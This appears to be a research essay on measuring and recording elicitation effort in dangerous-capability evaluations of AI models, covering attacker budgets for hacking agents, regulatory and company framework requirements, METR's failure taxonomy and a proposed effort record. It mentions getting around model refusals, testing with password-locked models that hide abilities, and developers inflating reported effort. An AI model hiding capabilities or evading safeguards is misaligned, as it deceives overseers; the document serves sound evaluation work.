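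*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested how much an attacker could improve a hacking agent built on an open model with a small, fixed compute budget. The attacker had no outside help and about a working day of time on one high-end chip, which costs a few tens of dollars. On puzzles from a high-school competition, the agent's success rate rose by more than 40% relative to its starting rate. The test set had only 36 puzzles and the model is now old, so the size of the gain may not carry over to current models. Still, the result suggests that evaluating an unmodified agent can understate what even an attacker with very little money could achieve.

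The budget in this experiment covers computing but not human labour. Wei and colleagues also distinguish between computing used to improve an agent in advance, which can help against many targets, and computing used during an attack. Some of the computing used during an attack goes on repeated attempts, which work best when the attacker can restart from the same position, but a live system may lock an account after several failed logins. The same budget therefore achieves less against some targets than others, so a harm model needs to include the conditions of the attack as well as the size of the budget.

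An attacker's budget may also depend on the AI model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that attackers may invest heavily in elicitation once a model offers them new abilities or large savings. An estimate based on what criminals spent on last year's models could then be too low for a much better model. The relevant information about governments is classified, the paper adds, so any estimate of a state attacker's budget is largely a guess.

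### What official texts and company frameworks require

*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of the EU code, contains three requirements for elicitation. Companies that sign it must:

- use at least state-of-the-art elicitation
- match the elicitation capabilities of the misuse actors in each risk scenario
- match the expected use of the model, for example with equivalent scaffolds and tools.

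The three requirements can call for different levels of effort. State-of-the-art elicitation probably goes well beyond what an amateur would manage, but a government with private data might do better still. A company that wants to meet all three requirements with one evaluation has to use the highest level.

The code also describes giving evaluators at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods, and calls for adequate staff, engineering support and computing for long, parallel and repeated runs. The amount of effort in 20 days depends on the size of the team. At eight hours a day, it could be 160 hours of work by one evaluator or 1,600 by ten.

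Companies must document their risk analysis in Model Reports, which go to the EU's AI Office. The glossary says a company could show that an evaluation is reproducible by, for example, releasing its elicitation techniques to the AI Office. But the elicitation requirements don't specify a unit of effort, so a company could describe every technique it used without giving a figure that an analyst could enter in a harm model.

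Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may show in other ways that they comply with the underlying law, and the European Commission was due to begin enforcement on 2 August 2026.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight AI companies reported with the code's elicitation requirements. The reported measures include flexible token limits in cyber evaluations and results over five attempts in some evaluations of chemical and biological risks. An analyst can use the number of attempts, but can use a "flexible" token limit only if the company also publishes how many tokens the model used.

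Company frameworks tend to set a high level of effort without quantifying it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists full capability elicitation among the elements the policies share, meaning an intention not to underestimate what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is more specific and aims for the "high end of expected elicitation by threat actors". Evaluators use the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best scaffolds available. They should also match the access attackers will have, for example by fine-tuning the model if OpenAI plans to release its weights.

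The framework treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge later. This is sensible, but an analyst can't work out from a lower bound alone how far above it to predict. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under Californian and EU law, adds safety margins. For example, OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule out that they had.

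OpenAI (2026) described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach when it published that second document in May 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the rewrite was under way by August, so the framework's wording on elicitation may change.

SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated how much twelve companies' frameworks commit them to, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. One company scored 75% on the criterion for matching threat actors' elicitation, so a fairly strong written commitment is possible. The ratings cover what companies have written, and a company may elicit more or less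 thoroughly than its framework suggests. Stelling and colleagues also found that phrases such as "as appropriate" often leave important decisions to the company, which makes it hard for outsiders to check whether it has kept a commitment.

### How far beyond the attacker should evaluators go?

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's view that evaluations should reflect the capabilities a motivated bad actor could probably reach with a comparable amount of fine-tuning, prompting and computing. Some further improvement is always possible, so there's no natural place to stop. One conservative policy would be to put in more "quality-weighted" effort than the attacker would, where the weighting presumably counts an expert's hour for more than a beginner's. Shah and colleagues think this is likely to be too conservative and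 a poor use of effort for improving safety, but they leave the right amount open.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* takes the stricter view that misuse evaluations work only if evaluators are better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. The two positions are closer than they look, because evaluators can be better without working longer. Unlike many attackers, they may have permission to fine-tune the model or access to a version without safety training.

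The number of attackers also matters. Suppose 100 attackers have the same budget, and the scores they elicit vary independently with a standard deviation of 4 points. By the best-of-n formula for prompts, the highest score should be about 10 points above the average. With γ = 15, evaluators would need about 4.6 times a typical attacker's effort to reach that score. It may therefore be reasonable for evaluators to exceed one attacker's effort when many people could attempt the same thing, but wasteful when the scenario involves a single group.

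Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, had already proposed a way to proceed without an exact figure. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Theirs is an inability argument, which tries to show that a model couldn't enable serious cyberattacks even without safeguards. The elicitation part has four main steps:

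1. Set the standard by the attacker. Limited elicitation may be enough for an unsophisticated one, while a sophisticated one calls for thorough work with tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning.
2. At the most demanding standard, keep improving the setup on practice tasks until avoidable failures disappear and further work yields little.
3. Document the process, and have independent reviewers check the report and the transcripts.
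4. Set capability thresholds low enough to allow for techniques and data that attackers have and evaluators don't.

The second step uses a stopping rule instead of a total amount of effort, so evaluators don't have to guess the attacker's budget. But evaluators who run out of ideas early will also see little further gain, and could stop too soon. The review in the third step is the main protection against this.

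The fourth step is easier to apply with an effort record. Suppose a model becomes dangerous once an attacker can get it to score 60 on a benchmark, and the attacker could use ten times the evaluators' effort. If γ is 15, the evaluators should set their threshold at 60 − 15 = 45. If γ could be anywhere from 10 to 20, they should set it at 60 − 20 = 40. Without a record of effort, nobody can tell whether a 15-point margin is large enough.

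Goemans and colleagues use qualitative risk thresholds because they think connecting evaluation results to a numerical threshold would suggest more rigour than current methods have. This is a fair objection to any benchmark-to-harm model that gives a single number, and a reason to publish predictions at several levels of effort.

Inability arguments also stop working once models become capable enough. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had met the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A developer can't argue that such a model is incapable of serious cyberattacks, so the case for releasing it has to rest on safeguards. Predictions at an attacker's level of effort still help show how strong those safeguards need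 to be.

### Why the level needs a date

An attacker with $10,000 can do more each year, even with the same AI model. Token prices halved over about three months of 2026 in an index cited by ITPro. If the attacker spends the whole budget on tokens and the analyst measures effort at the anchor study's prices, that halving doubles the attacker's effort. With δ = 5, the predicted uplift rises by 1.5 points.

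A freely shared scaffold can have a larger effect. The attacker couldn't afford to build the 400-hour scaffold from the earlier example, which would cost $60,000 at $150 an hour. Once someone publishes it, the attacker can adapt it in ten hours for $1,500 and spend the remaining $8,500 on running it. If effort includes all the work behind the result, the attacker's effort rises from $10,000 to $70,000, which adds 4.2 points to the predicted uplift. In a plan for cybersecurity, OpenAI says it expects techniques to spread this way and open-source alternatives to improve over time.

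The date should depend on how long the prediction has to hold. If a developer can withdraw a model or add safeguards, the prediction only needs to hold until the developer has run the next evaluation and responded to it. Shah and colleagues note that developers already use safety buffers, sometimes expressed as a number of months, because they can't run evaluations constantly.

Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, and Goemans and colleagues argue that the safety case for such a model needs more foresight. If the number of tokens a dollar buys doubled every year, an attacker with the same budget could buy eight times as many after three years. That would add 4.5 points, before counting any gains from better scaffolds.

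A complete description of the effort level might be "one skilled person with $10,000, at December 2026 prices, using the scaffolds public at that time". A year later, the analyst can update the prediction by recalculating the effort ratio from the recorded hours and tokens, without refitting the model.

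## Can developers, safety institutes and outside evaluators record effort in the same way?

A harm model needs records of hours and tokens from every organisation whose scores it uses. If a developer logs hours, a government institute logs tokens and an outside team logs neither, an analyst can't put their scores into the same regression. Evaluators who followed the existing guidance would document elicitation much better than most do now, but the guidance focuses more on what they did than on how much they did.

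### What the guidance asks for

The broadest international guidance is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from July 2026. The Network brings together nine countries and the EU, and the document is for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic marking. It asks them to document every iteration of a prompt or setting, including what they changed, why, and how the results changed. They should also record:

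- the settings they discarded, and why they chose the final ones
- the reasoning-effort setting and the number of trials per question
- whether safeguards were on, and any attempts to get around them
- the model's version and provider, and the exact version of the evaluation code.

The Network also tells evaluators to keep full logs and label each run as debugging, development or final testing. With those labels, an analyst could count the tokens used in development separately from those used in the final benchmark. The glossary lists token counts and timestamps as examples of the data that accompany a log, so logs that follow the guidance would probably include both. But the Network doesn't ask here for a token budget by name, or for hours of work. The document also doesn't cover evaluations of agents, where token budgets matter most.

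The Network wants all models scored the same way, but accepts different prompts and settings when the aim is to find out what each model can do. Evaluators can therefore follow this guidance and still put far more work into one model than another. The iteration log would then be the main evidence of unequal effort.

Another recommendation would give harm modellers less precise scores. The Network suggests tuning prompts on 70–80% of a benchmark's questions and reporting the score on the other 20–30%, figures it calls a rule of thumb. This removes the false gain from picking the best of many prompts on the same questions. But on a 100-question benchmark, it leaves about 25 questions for the final score, which doubles the standard error of a score near 50% from 5 points to 10.

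The Network's document builds on NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The Network was still citing that draft in July. According to The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), the draft's settings for agents include the scaffold, the stopping conditions and budgets in tokens, time and cost. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by Princeton University researchers, describes further practices, such as documenting the test settings, reporting results for each question and releasing transcripts. Of all this guidance, the draft seems to come closest to recommending that evaluators report a usable figure for inference compute.

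Effort in anchor studies may get separate guidance. On 24 November 2026, NIST invited comments until 22 February on its draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current name for AI. The final version would be a good place to ask for participants' training, tools and hours, since the Network's document excludes uplift studies.

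The UK's approach began as an internal standard. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist that its researchers use across different kinds of risk. They choose a baseline, run a pilot study and report results in a consistent format, including techniques that didn't work. The institute treats the more intuitive and creative parts of elicitation, which are also the hardest to count, as "evolving norms".

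Developers who follow STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, state which version of a model they tested, what safeguards it had and how they elicited its capabilities. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) classifies STREAM as covering part of what a report should contain, without a format for the logs of individual runs.

| Item | Guidance that covers it |
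|---|---|
| Token budget | NIST's draft, for agents |
| Iteration log | The Network |
| Discarded settings | The Network; AISI, through its reporting of negative results |
| Hours of work | The Network and METR don't ask for them |
| Scaffold version | NIST's draft covers the scaffold; the Network asks for the version of the evaluation code |
| Safeguards status | The Network and STREAM |

### METR's three kinds of failure

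METR's 2024 guidelines try to estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of elicitation, without requiring the evaluators to do all of it. Evaluators start with basic fine-tuning and the best scaffold available, then sort the remaining failures into three kinds:

- A spurious failure has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. Examples are a refusal, or a bug that cuts off the instructions.
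- A real failure has no obvious fix, such as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept.
- A tradeoff has a fix that helps on some tasks and may hurt on others. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but one that never checks will make more mistakes.

Evaluators first work through the failures on a set of practice tasks. They can stop once they have dealt with all the spurious failures and either addressed every major type of failure, or addressed the five most important causes and found that new ones keep appearing. On the final test, they can repair a spurious failure and rerun the task, or count it as a success. Real failures count as failures. Evaluators can either repair tradeoffs during the final test or leave those that remain after the practice tasks.

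Counting refusals as successes can raise a score a good deal with hardly any recorded effort. Suppose a model solves 45 of 100 tasks and refuses 8 others. Counting those refusals as successes raises the score to 53. With the earlier γ of 15, the 8 extra points equal the gain from multiplying effort by 3.4. A harm model therefore needs both scores, or at least the number of failures that the evaluators corrected.

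It's unclear whether two teams would classify failures the same way. For example, METR lists using only a few of the available tools, when they suit the task poorly, as a spurious failure, but lists choosing the wrong tool in general as a tradeoff. METR says a careful person without special expertise should be able to spot and correct the spurious failures that come from a model's habits. This helps somewhat, but METR describes its recommendations as informed guesses and had not confirmed by experiment that the three kinds of failure are distinct.

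### What evaluators publish

Even careful published work reports effort in different units. The table compares figures from three 2026 reports discussed earlier. EdgeBench is a research benchmark, not a safety report, but it comes from a company that develops its own models.

| Evaluator | Report | Effort during the test |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, a government institute | Token budgets on seven benchmarks | 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt in the main experiment, five attempts per task |
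| Irregular, an outside security company | Joint cyber study with AISI | Up to 1,000 turns, with the average cost ranging from under $1 to about $20 for most challenges |
| ByteDance, a developer | EdgeBench | At least 12 hours per task |

An analyst can't convert 1,000 turns or 12 hours into tokens without the logs. None of the figures covers the work of building the scaffold.

Most published results come with far less information than these. Reuel and colleagues collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and checked whether each combination of model, benchmark and metric came with the minimum settings needed to repeat the test. Of 50,461 combinations, 96.5% lacked at least one setting, and 95.6% lacked the maximum number of tokens. For agent benchmarks, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run were always missing.

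For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that developers and outside evaluators had both reported, developers supplied none of the basic settings and outside evaluators supplied 16.6% on average. This comparison is small, and the audit covers benchmarks of every kind, not just tests of dangerous capabilities. Reuel and colleagues also built their collection partly by copying leaderboards, so it may omit a setting that a developer gave only in a long report. In addition, the maximum number of tokens usually applies to a single response and is much smaller than an agent's budget for a whole attempt. Even so, an analyst who starts from public results will rarely find the effort figures that a harm model needs.

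Analysts could compare reports of the same test to see how much the missing settings matter, but 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. The audit's 5% threshold doesn't account for chance variation, so some of these differences may be noise. Unequal effort could explain others, but analysts would need the missing records to check.

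### Why the records differ

Evaluators don't all get the same access. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that developers frequently give the US government's evaluators models with reduced or no safeguards. An outside team that has only the public version may spend 100 hours getting around refusals that the government's team never sees. Its record would show more effort, even though it had less time left for elicitation that improves the model's performance. The best solution is to record access separately and leave the hours spent on safeguards out of the main total. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) already includes the method of access, the tools, the computing conditions and the inference budget in what an evaluation should describe.

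Even if every team records its access to a model, some still won't be able to fine-tune it. If fine-tuning would add 20 points to a score, an analyst can't assume that more hours spent on prompts would make up the difference, and should treat evaluations with and without fine-tuning as different measurements. But if one well-equipped team tests a few models both ways, others can use the difference in scores as a rough correction.

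Short testing windows limit how much effort evaluators can put in, but evaluators can still record it. If a team has only a week, it can report that, and the harm model can adjust for it. The larger problem is that a week of testing covers only a short stretch of the effort curve. According to Edwards, the US agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow testing both before and after release, so a second round with a larger budget could extend the curve.

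Companies have a reasonable case for keeping prompts, scaffold code and fine-tuning data private as trade secrets, but an analyst building a harm model mainly needs to know the amount of effort. A developer could publish that it used 600 hours and 2 billion tokens without describing its techniques. If even those figures reveal too much, it could publish a range that spans a factor of about three, which is half a step on a scale of powers of ten. The range would still be useful, because an analyst who used its middle on a logarithmic scale would misstate the adjusted score by at most 3.75 points with a γ of 15, and typically by about 2.

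Developers could give the full record to a government body in confidence. The EU code's Model Reports already provide one route. In the United States, NIST's evaluation centre has been working with the nonprofit OpenMined since March 2026 on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential, as Edwards also reports. Confidential disclosure helps the official who receives the record, but it helps outside harm modellers only if that official can publish totals or confirm that a company's published range is right.

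Hours are harder to record because engineers rarely time their work. Software can reconstruct part of the total from the timestamps on test runs and the dated changes in the code's version history. If a team runs tests at 10:00, 10:20 and 11:00, someone was probably working on elicitation for that hour. Two tests a day apart are much weaker evidence of time worked, and in 2026 an agent may have run both of them overnight. Logs also leave out the time people spend reading transcripts or talking to a virologist. Weekly estimates from each team member, made before the results are known, would cover most of this missing time. For older evaluations, a best guess with a range is still useful.

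Teams need a rule for recording work shared between projects more than they need better software. The simplest rule is to record the hours spent building a scaffold separately from the hours spent adapting it, so that analysts can add them if they wish. Nobody knows the original hours for public scaffolds, so teams would have to record the name and version in place of the building hours.

### Inflated effort and the second team

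A harm model that accounts for effort also gives developers a reason to exaggerate their effort, because more benchmark effort at a given score lowers the predicted harm. With the coefficients from the earlier example, a company could cut its model's predicted uplift by 7.5 percentage points by claiming 1,000 hours when it had spent 100. It could inflate its effort without lying outright by counting meetings, 50 trivial edits to the same prompt, or millions of tokens that an agent used repeating itself.

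Automatic logs make false totals harder to produce, but they don't measure the quality of the work. METR's guidelines come closer to testing it. Under these guidelines, evaluators should declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that they don't expect another team to beat their score by much. Ideally, another team then tests this by trying to beat the score.

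Suppose the first team reports a score of 45 after 400 hours. If γ is also 15 for hours of work, a competent team should score about 30 after 40 hours. If the second team scores 60 in those 40 hours, the first team either overstated its effort or used it badly. In both cases the analyst should use the higher score and no longer assume that the model had 400 hours of competent elicitation.

A result of 45 from the second team is less informative, because the model may be unable to score much higher or both teams may have missed the same technique. Reading the first team's transcripts also gives the second team an unfair advantage, so it should start without them if the aim is to check the hours. It can read them afterwards if the aim is to find the highest score.

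Repeating an evaluation in full could double its price. An auditor could reduce this by choosing one evaluation in ten at random and giving the second team a tenth of the reported hours, which would add only about 1% to the total hours. Competitions like Palisade's hacking contest could also supply second teams, provided the tasks are hard enough to distinguish the best agents.

METR also suggests testing the whole procedure on a "password-locked" model, which developers have trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. Evaluators without the password try to recover the hidden ability, and someone with it can check how close they came. The test therefore has a known answer to measure elicitation against, which a second team can't provide. But a locked model may be easier or harder to elicit than an ordinary one, so the result is better for comparing teams than for estimating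 what they would miss in practice.

### A scale from IT security

Laboratories that certify IT products have been scoring a similar kind of effort for many years. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for IT security, they rate how much an attacker needs in order to break a product. The rater gives points for five factors and adds them up. These are the main values in version 3.1 of the method:

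| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | 0 for up to a day, 4 for up to a month, 7 for up to two months, 10 for up to three, 17 for up to six, 19 for longer |
| Expertise | 0 for a layman, 3 for a proficient person, 6 for an expert, 8 for experts in several fields |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 for public, 3 for restricted, 7 for sensitive, 11 for critical |
| Access to the product | 0 for unlimited, 1 for easy, 4 for moderate, 10 for difficult |
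| Equipment | 0 for standard, 4 for specialised, 7 for bespoke, 9 for several bespoke kinds |

A total below 10 is "basic", 10–13 is "enhanced-basic", 14–19 is "moderate" and 20–24 is "high". Suppose an expert breaks a product in three weeks with public information, moderate access and standard equipment. The total is 4 + 6 + 0 + 4 + 0 = 14, which is moderate. If a second rater considers the same attacker proficient rather than expert, the total drops to 11 and the rating to enhanced-basic.

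European certifiers and laboratories apparently found the written definitions insufficient for smart cards, so they produced their own guide with separate point tables and examples. They score the work of finding an attack separately from the work of repeating it. Raters of AI elicitation would probably need worked examples too. The separate scoring is also worth copying, because development is like finding an attack and inference is like repeating it.

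The point total would make a poor covariate. Doubling the time from one month to two adds 3 points, and doubling it from three months to six adds 7, but the two changes are equal on the logarithmic scale that the harm model uses. Adding the factors also treats sensitive knowledge as equivalent to several weeks of work, whether or not it has that effect on an AI model's score. An effort record should keep the raw hours, tokens and access conditions so that analysts can combine them in whatever way the data support.

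### A minimal effort record

The record below has ten fields. The last column shows the entries for the FrontierMath runs in McFadyen and colleagues' token experiment at AISI. "Team" marks an entry that the evaluators would need to supply or confirm from their own records.

| Field | Definition | FrontierMath runs |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, exact version, provider and test dates | One record for each of six Anthropic and OpenAI models |
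| Access | Public version or special access; safeguards on or off; any fine-tuning by the evaluators | Team |
| Tokens per attempt | The limit and the average actually used, with cached input, output and other models' tokens listed separately | Limit of 10 million, including input, output and reasoning but not the judge; average use: team |
| Attempts | Number per task and the rule for combining them | Five under each condition, averaged |
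| Answers and feedback | Number of answers allowed in one attempt, and what the model learns after each | Up to 999; in one condition the model learned whether each was correct |
| Scaffold | Name, version, tools and handling of long histories | One simple scaffold; a summary replaces earlier turns after 130,000 tokens; version: team |
| Development hours | Hours by experienced and inexperienced staff, with inherited work on a separate line | Team |
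| Development tokens | All tokens used before the final test, including those used by agents that wrote prompts or code | Team |
| Versions scored | Number of prompts and scaffolds that the team ran and scored, including discarded ones | Team |
| Corrected failures | Number of failed tasks that evaluators repaired or counted as successes, and the score without these corrections | Team |

Each number also needs a letter showing its origin: L for an automatic log, R for a record made at the time, and E for a later estimate. An analyst could then give the estimates a wider margin of error.

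The fields on inference are mostly easy to complete from a description of the experiment, but the ones on development depend on the team having kept records before it knew whether anyone would ask for them. This is a good reason to collect as much as possible automatically. Reuel and colleagues argue that long forms have had little uptake because they make evaluators copy out information already recorded elsewhere. Their system draws on existing records and accepts incomplete entries, but shows the reader which fields are empty. An effort record could work the same way, with evaluation software filling in tokens, attempts and versions, and people adding only hours, access conditions and corrected failures.

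A record of actual token use needs both an average and a spread, because an agent can use very different numbers of tokens on two runs of the same task. The *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* recommends running each task several times to measure this variation, which it calls "resource consistency", and the Princeton team used five runs.

Ten fields are too many for a regression with only a handful of anchor studies. An analyst might include only tokens per attempt in the regression and use the other fields to decide which evaluations are similar enough to compare. The record still needs all ten, because leaving out any one could hide a difference large enough to change a score by several points.

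### Would two teams fill it in alike?

A reliability study would have two teams complete the record for the same evaluations, each working from the published report, the logs and the project's time records. The teams would first practise together on a few worked examples, as the experience with smart cards suggests, and then code a new set independently. The set should include evaluations by developers, government institutes and outside groups, since agreement on one organisation's tidy logs would be weak evidence of agreement on the rest.

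For fields with categories, such as whether safeguards were on, the usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose the teams code 40 evaluations and agree on whether safeguards were on in 36 of them, or 90%. Each team codes safeguards as on in 30 and off in 10. By chance alone they would agree 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time, so κ is 0.275/0.375, or 0.73. With only 40 evaluations, the 95% interval runs from about 0.49 to 0.98, too wide to be of much use. With 160, it would run from about 0.61 to 0.86.

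Hours and tokens need a different measure, because two teams will almost never record the same number. The analyst can compare the logarithms of their figures instead. If the teams typically differ by a factor of two, and their errors are independent and equal in size, each team's errors have a variance of about 0.045 on the log scale. In a data set with the same spread of effort as the three invented models, about 83% of the variance in the recorded figures would then reflect real differences in effort. If the teams typically differed by a factor of ten, the share would be only 31%, and the effort covariate would be mostly noise.

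How much disagreement is acceptable depends on how much it changes the forecast. With a γ of 15 and half a point of uplift per point of ability, a twofold disagreement about effort changes the adjusted score by 4.5 points and the predicted uplift by 2.3 points, which is tolerable compared with the uncertainty in existing anchor studies. A tenfold disagreement changes the predicted uplift by 7.5 points, which could move a model across a risk threshold. The researchers should set the limit before they see the results, and drop or redefine any field that exceeds it.

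An earlier study gives some reason to expect agreement on the categories. When Reuel and colleagues had two reviewers independently code 730 recommendations from 52 papers on evaluation, κ was between 0.865 and 0.895 for the dimensions that allowed only one label. But the reviewers were sorting written advice, which is probably easier than reconstructing how long a team spent on a scaffold. In a study of effort, I expect agreement to be high for tokens, low for hours, and in between for the sorting of failures.

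The teams could agree on a figure that is wrong. If a developer reports 1,000 hours of work when the true figure is 100, both teams may copy down 1,000. The study should therefore include some evaluations in which automatic logs recorded the work from the start. One group of coders would see those logs, and the other would see only what an outsider normally gets. The difference between their answers would show how far an outsider's record of effort can be trusted.
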